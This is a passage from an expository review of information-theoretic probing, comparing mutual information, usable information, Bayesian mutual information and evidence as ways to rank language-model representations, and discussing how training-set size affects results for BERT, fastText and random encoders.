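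According to the paper, the excess per label should rise in this way when fine-tuning teaches a model something new, and fall from the start when fine-tuning only elicits an ability the model already has. In the table, B follows the teaching pattern and A the elicitation pattern. This distinction could help address Kunz and Kuhlmann's complaint that researchers have not defined the difference between a probe learning a task and extracting structure already there. But the pattern also depends on the training procedure. In fine-tuning, the codelength comes from the first pass through the data, while the test loss comes after all the passes, so a low learning rate can increase the excess regardless of what the model had already learned.

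The paper's examples are calculations on toy models, but it also previews experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models. The excess per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. First training a model on a skill such as multiplication turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the excess dropped to nearly zero.

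*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with excess description length in which a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. It also uses the measure to predict when methods that train only a small number of weights will do worse than full fine-tuning. These results support using the measure to study what fine-tuning adds to a model, but they do not test whether it can rank fixed encoders by how easily a probe learns from them.

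## The limit of unlimited data, and whether n is a confound at all

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. More labelled data usually makes a probe better, so their argument is also a reason to use the largest training set available.

They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information:

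I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here Y is the label and R the representation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which is also the lowest expected loss any probe could reach. A trained probe's expected loss is higher:

L(n) = H(Y | R) + E[ KL(p ‖ p̂ₙ) ]

The second term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Subtracting L(n) from H(Y) therefore underestimates the mutual information on average, and a better probe brings the estimate closer to the true value. A small training set increases the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so it only adds error. In the parity example, the raw string has 1 bit of mutual information with the label and the noisy copy has 0.53 bits, so the noisy copy leads at n = 10 only because the probe on the raw string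 needs more data.

For the same reason, Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning a task and extracting structure that is already in the representation. They also question selectivity, which penalises probes for memorising, because memorising words is part of learning a language.

### Why a random encoder ties with a trained one

An encoder computes its representation from the sentence alone. Anyone who has the sentence could run the encoder, so the representation cannot reveal anything about the label that the sentence does not. This is the data processing inequality. With S for the sentence and the position of the word in it,

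I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S)

Now suppose the encoder never gives two different inputs the same vector. Some function g then recovers the input from the vector, and the inequality also applies to g:

I(Y; S) = I(Y; g(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

The two quantities must therefore be equal, whether or not the encoder is trained. A random encoder that keeps inputs distinct has exactly as much information about the label as a trained one, so their learning curves end at the same height given unlimited data and a flexible enough probe.

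Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption about distinct vectors mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely if one ignores computer rounding. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models. With random starting weights and smooth activation functions, different texts get different vectors at the last word with probability one, and any finite amount of ordinary training preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. Coarse rounding of the weights or vectors can still give different texts the same vector.

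The tie holds only between encoders that receive the same words. In a decoder-only transformer, as in Zhang and Bowman's left-to-right language model, a word's vector contains nothing about the words that follow. ELMo's layer 0 ignores context altogether, and an average of word vectors ignores word order. Mutual information can distinguish these representations from ones that keep the whole sentence. For the latter, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in the vectors makes no sense under this definition, because the answer already follows from the theorem. A perfect probe would measure how much context helps with tagging, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT.

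### What the estimates for BERT measured

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless estimated how much information multilingual BERT's vectors contain about a word's tag in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural probes with randomly chosen sizes and settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and measured its loss on test data. They compared BERT with fastText, whose trained vectors are built from word fragments and ignore context. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they must contain at least as much information about its tag as fastText's.

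The estimates for part of speech often contradicted this. BERT led in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9 percent of the total uncertainty about the tag. On the task of naming the grammatical link between two words, BERT led in all eleven, by at most 12 percent. The table gives the part-of-speech results for six languages, along with those of a baseline that assigns each distinct word a fixed random vector.

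| Language | Training words | Loss, BERT (bits) | Loss, fastText (bits) | Loss, random word vectors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.43 |

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to finite training sets, which left the probes on BERT further from the true probabilities than the probes on fastText. Training-set size alone cannot explain the results, since BERT did better than fastText in Marathi with 3,000 words and worse in Finnish with 160,000.

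The last column is a larger problem for using all the data and treating the result as mutual information. Both fastText and the random vectors identify only the word, so they carry the same information about its tag. Yet with more than a million Czech training words, the loss was 0.57 bits on the random vectors and 0.11 on fastText. The probe can't predict a new word's tag from a random vector, and new words keep appearing however large the corpus is. Pimentel and colleagues note that learning such a mapping in full would take a dataset containing every word in the language. At the dataset sizes researchers have, differences between these estimates therefore partly measure how hard each representation is to learn from. The paper ends by asking for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but does not attempt one.

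### The encrypted message

The standard objection to mutual information comes from cryptography. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) imagine intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else. Decrypting them adds no mutual information but makes the plans much easier to predict.

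Whitney and colleagues add that the obstacle can be a shortage of data. Two variables can completely determine each other through a relationship so complex that confirming it would take exponentially many examples. A random encoder's vectors pose a milder version of this problem. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers the text from a transformer's internal states by trying candidate words until one reproduces the observed vector, but it needs the network's weights. A probe has only the vectors and their labels, so it must learn any decoding from the n examples.

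A similar problem arises in research that intervenes on a network's internal states. Researchers test whether a network carries out a certain algorithm by mapping its states to the algorithm's variables, changing those states, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, even untrained language models perfectly matched an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough. Here too, the existence of a map does not distinguish trained networks from random ones, though its complexity may.

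### Limiting the predictor

Xu and colleagues define usable information by restricting who does the predicting. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y | R) is the lowest expected loss any member of V can reach from the representation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss without the representation. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so an encoder can create usable information by rearranging what is in its input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the usual case in probing, where a representation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form and so has high mutual information with the property but little information that a linear probe can use.

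Under this definition, the raw string in the parity example has 0 bits of usable information for linear probes, because they cannot learn the parity of two or more positions. The noisy copy still has 0.53 bits, so it ranks above the raw string, even though the raw string has higher mutual information.

But choosing V leaves n unspecified, because H_V(Y | R) is the loss of the best predictor in V, whether or not anyone has enough data to find it. If V contains all the parity rules, the usable information in the raw string is 1 bit, even though a probe that can learn any of those rules is still at chance after 10 examples. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, n affects only the estimation error, and their bound on that error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Usable information is therefore the end point of the learning curve for a restricted probe. Kutluozen and colleagues' argument about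 linear probes suggests that restricting the probe may not separate trained encoders from random ones either.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Its simplest estimate is the area between the learning curve and the final loss, much like excess description length. The paper calls this estimate crude and not rigorous.

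### Information after n examples

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make n part of the definition. They consider an agent that starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible probe settings, and updates it on a set dₙ of n labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is how much the representation then helps the agent to predict new labels:

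I(R → Y | dₙ) = H(Y | dₙ) − H(Y | R, dₙ)

The first term is the agent's expected loss on new data when it predicts from the label frequencies in dₙ, and the second is its expected loss when it also has the representation. With Pimentel and Cotterell's priors, the value is zero before the first example. Under some technical conditions, as n grows, the value approaches mutual information if the true probabilities are among the agent's possible settings, and usable information otherwise.

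The value can also be negative when the representation leads the agent to overconfident mistakes. And an encoder can add information for the agent. In one proof, the label depends on how far a number lies above or below an average that the agent doesn't know. Subtracting the average in advance adds no mutual information, but the agent no longer has to learn the average from examples.

In the online-code example, if the four labels are equally common, predicting from frequencies alone gives a loss of about 2 bits. After 100 examples, representation A therefore gives the agent about 1.4 bits and representation B about 0.5. After 800, A gives about 1.6 and B about 1.85. The frequency term is the same for every representation trained on the same examples, so the measure ranks representations exactly as their losses at that n do. Unlike the loss, the measure is zero when a representation does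 no better than label frequencies, and it requires n to be reported with the result.

In their main experiment, Pimentel and Cotterell studied part-of-speech tagging and the labelling of grammatical relations between words in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 training-set sizes per task, spaced logarithmically from one example to the whole dataset. For each size they drew a random probe configuration, with up to two hidden layers, and trained a probe with that configuration on each representation. The English representations were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), fastText and fixed random word vectors.

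On part of speech, the random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it, most clearly in English. This is what the theory predicts for two representations with equal mutual information. ALBERT gave the most information in English. On English grammatical links, the three BERT-like encoders had negative values with very little data, while fastText stayed positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to the agent overfitting because of long vectors and a weak prior.

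Some of that effect may come from how they approximated the agent. A true Bayesian agent averages over all plausible probe settings, but they used only the single most probable one, which tends to make predictions too confident. Each training-set size also had its own random probe configuration, so differences between neighbouring points partly reflect changes in the probe.

### Bayesian evidence and the online code

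Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that the point of a pretrained representation is to let a model learn a task from fewer examples. They score a representation by its evidence, the probability that a probe with settings drawn at random from the prior would assign to all n labels in the dataset:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

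Here θ stands for the probe's settings, and every probability also depends on the representations. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability, while one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many possible labellings. For each representation, Immer and colleagues choose the probe design with the highest evidence.

The evidence is closely related to the online code. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of all the labels is the product of the probability of each label given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

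−log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ) = − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the loss on label i of an ideal Bayesian learner that has updated on the previous i − 1 labels. It is also the length of the code Alice needs to send that label if she and Bob update after every label, so the learner's online codelength equals its negative log evidence. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes the same sum as the area under a Bayesian training curve.

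Suppose there are two tags, noun and verb, the representation is uninformative, and the learner's prior is uniform over noun frequencies between 0 and 1. If the labels are noun, noun, verb, the learner assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which correspond to codelengths of 1, 0.58 and 2 bits. The product of the probabilities is 1/12, which equals the integral, and the total codelength is −log₂(1/12), or 3.58 bits. In the order verb, noun, noun, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and their product is still 1/12. Unlike the codelength from trained probes, an ideal learner's total never depends on the order of the examples.

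The equality also means that evidence depends on n, as codelength does. If the losses of A and B came from ideal learners, evidence would favour A with 800 labels and B with 1,600. Evidence is also sensitive to the start of the curve in the same way. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that a vague prior can greatly lower the evidence even when the model predicts well after a few examples, so evidence can favour the model that generalises worse. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the use of evidence, citing theorems that guarantee good performance on new data for a model with high evidence if the Bayesian updating is done correctly.

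Across 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found higher evidence for random representations than for pretrained ones, and they present this as a solution to the problem of random encoders that score well. But their random representation is a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so it does not identify the word and has no information about the label at any n. Zhang and Bowman's random encoder is a harder test because its vectors preserve the words and their neighbours. Immer and colleagues also attribute the good scores of random encoders to overfitting, but overfitting does not easily explain why scores on held-out text improve as the probe gets more data.

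Their comparisons between trained representations are more informative. FastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for predicting tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, where words consist of many meaningful parts. BERT was better at predicting case in every language except Turkish, and at labeling grammatical links in all six languages.

### The role of n in each question

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions.

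| Question | Suitable measure | Role of n |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Mutual information, or usable information for a chosen family of probes | A nuisance |
| How easily can a probe learn the label? | Sample complexity, or the learning curve and its area | The thing measured, or the range it covers |
| Which representation suits a given labelling budget? | Loss or accuracy at that budget | A setting |

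When a comparison is meant to test whether information is present, n can bias it even if every representation gets the same number of examples, because the remaining error is larger for representations that are harder to learn from. More data is the right remedy, but the Czech results suggest how much may be needed. For encoders that keep their inputs distinct, the theorem already answers the question for mutual information without an experiment.

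A researcher studying ease of learning should not remove the effect of n, because the number of extra labels that a random encoder needs is the result. To compute codelength or evidence, the researcher still has to choose the size of the dataset, so n is also partly a setting in those measures.

With a labelling budget, n is known, and what the representations would score with unlimited data is irrelevant.
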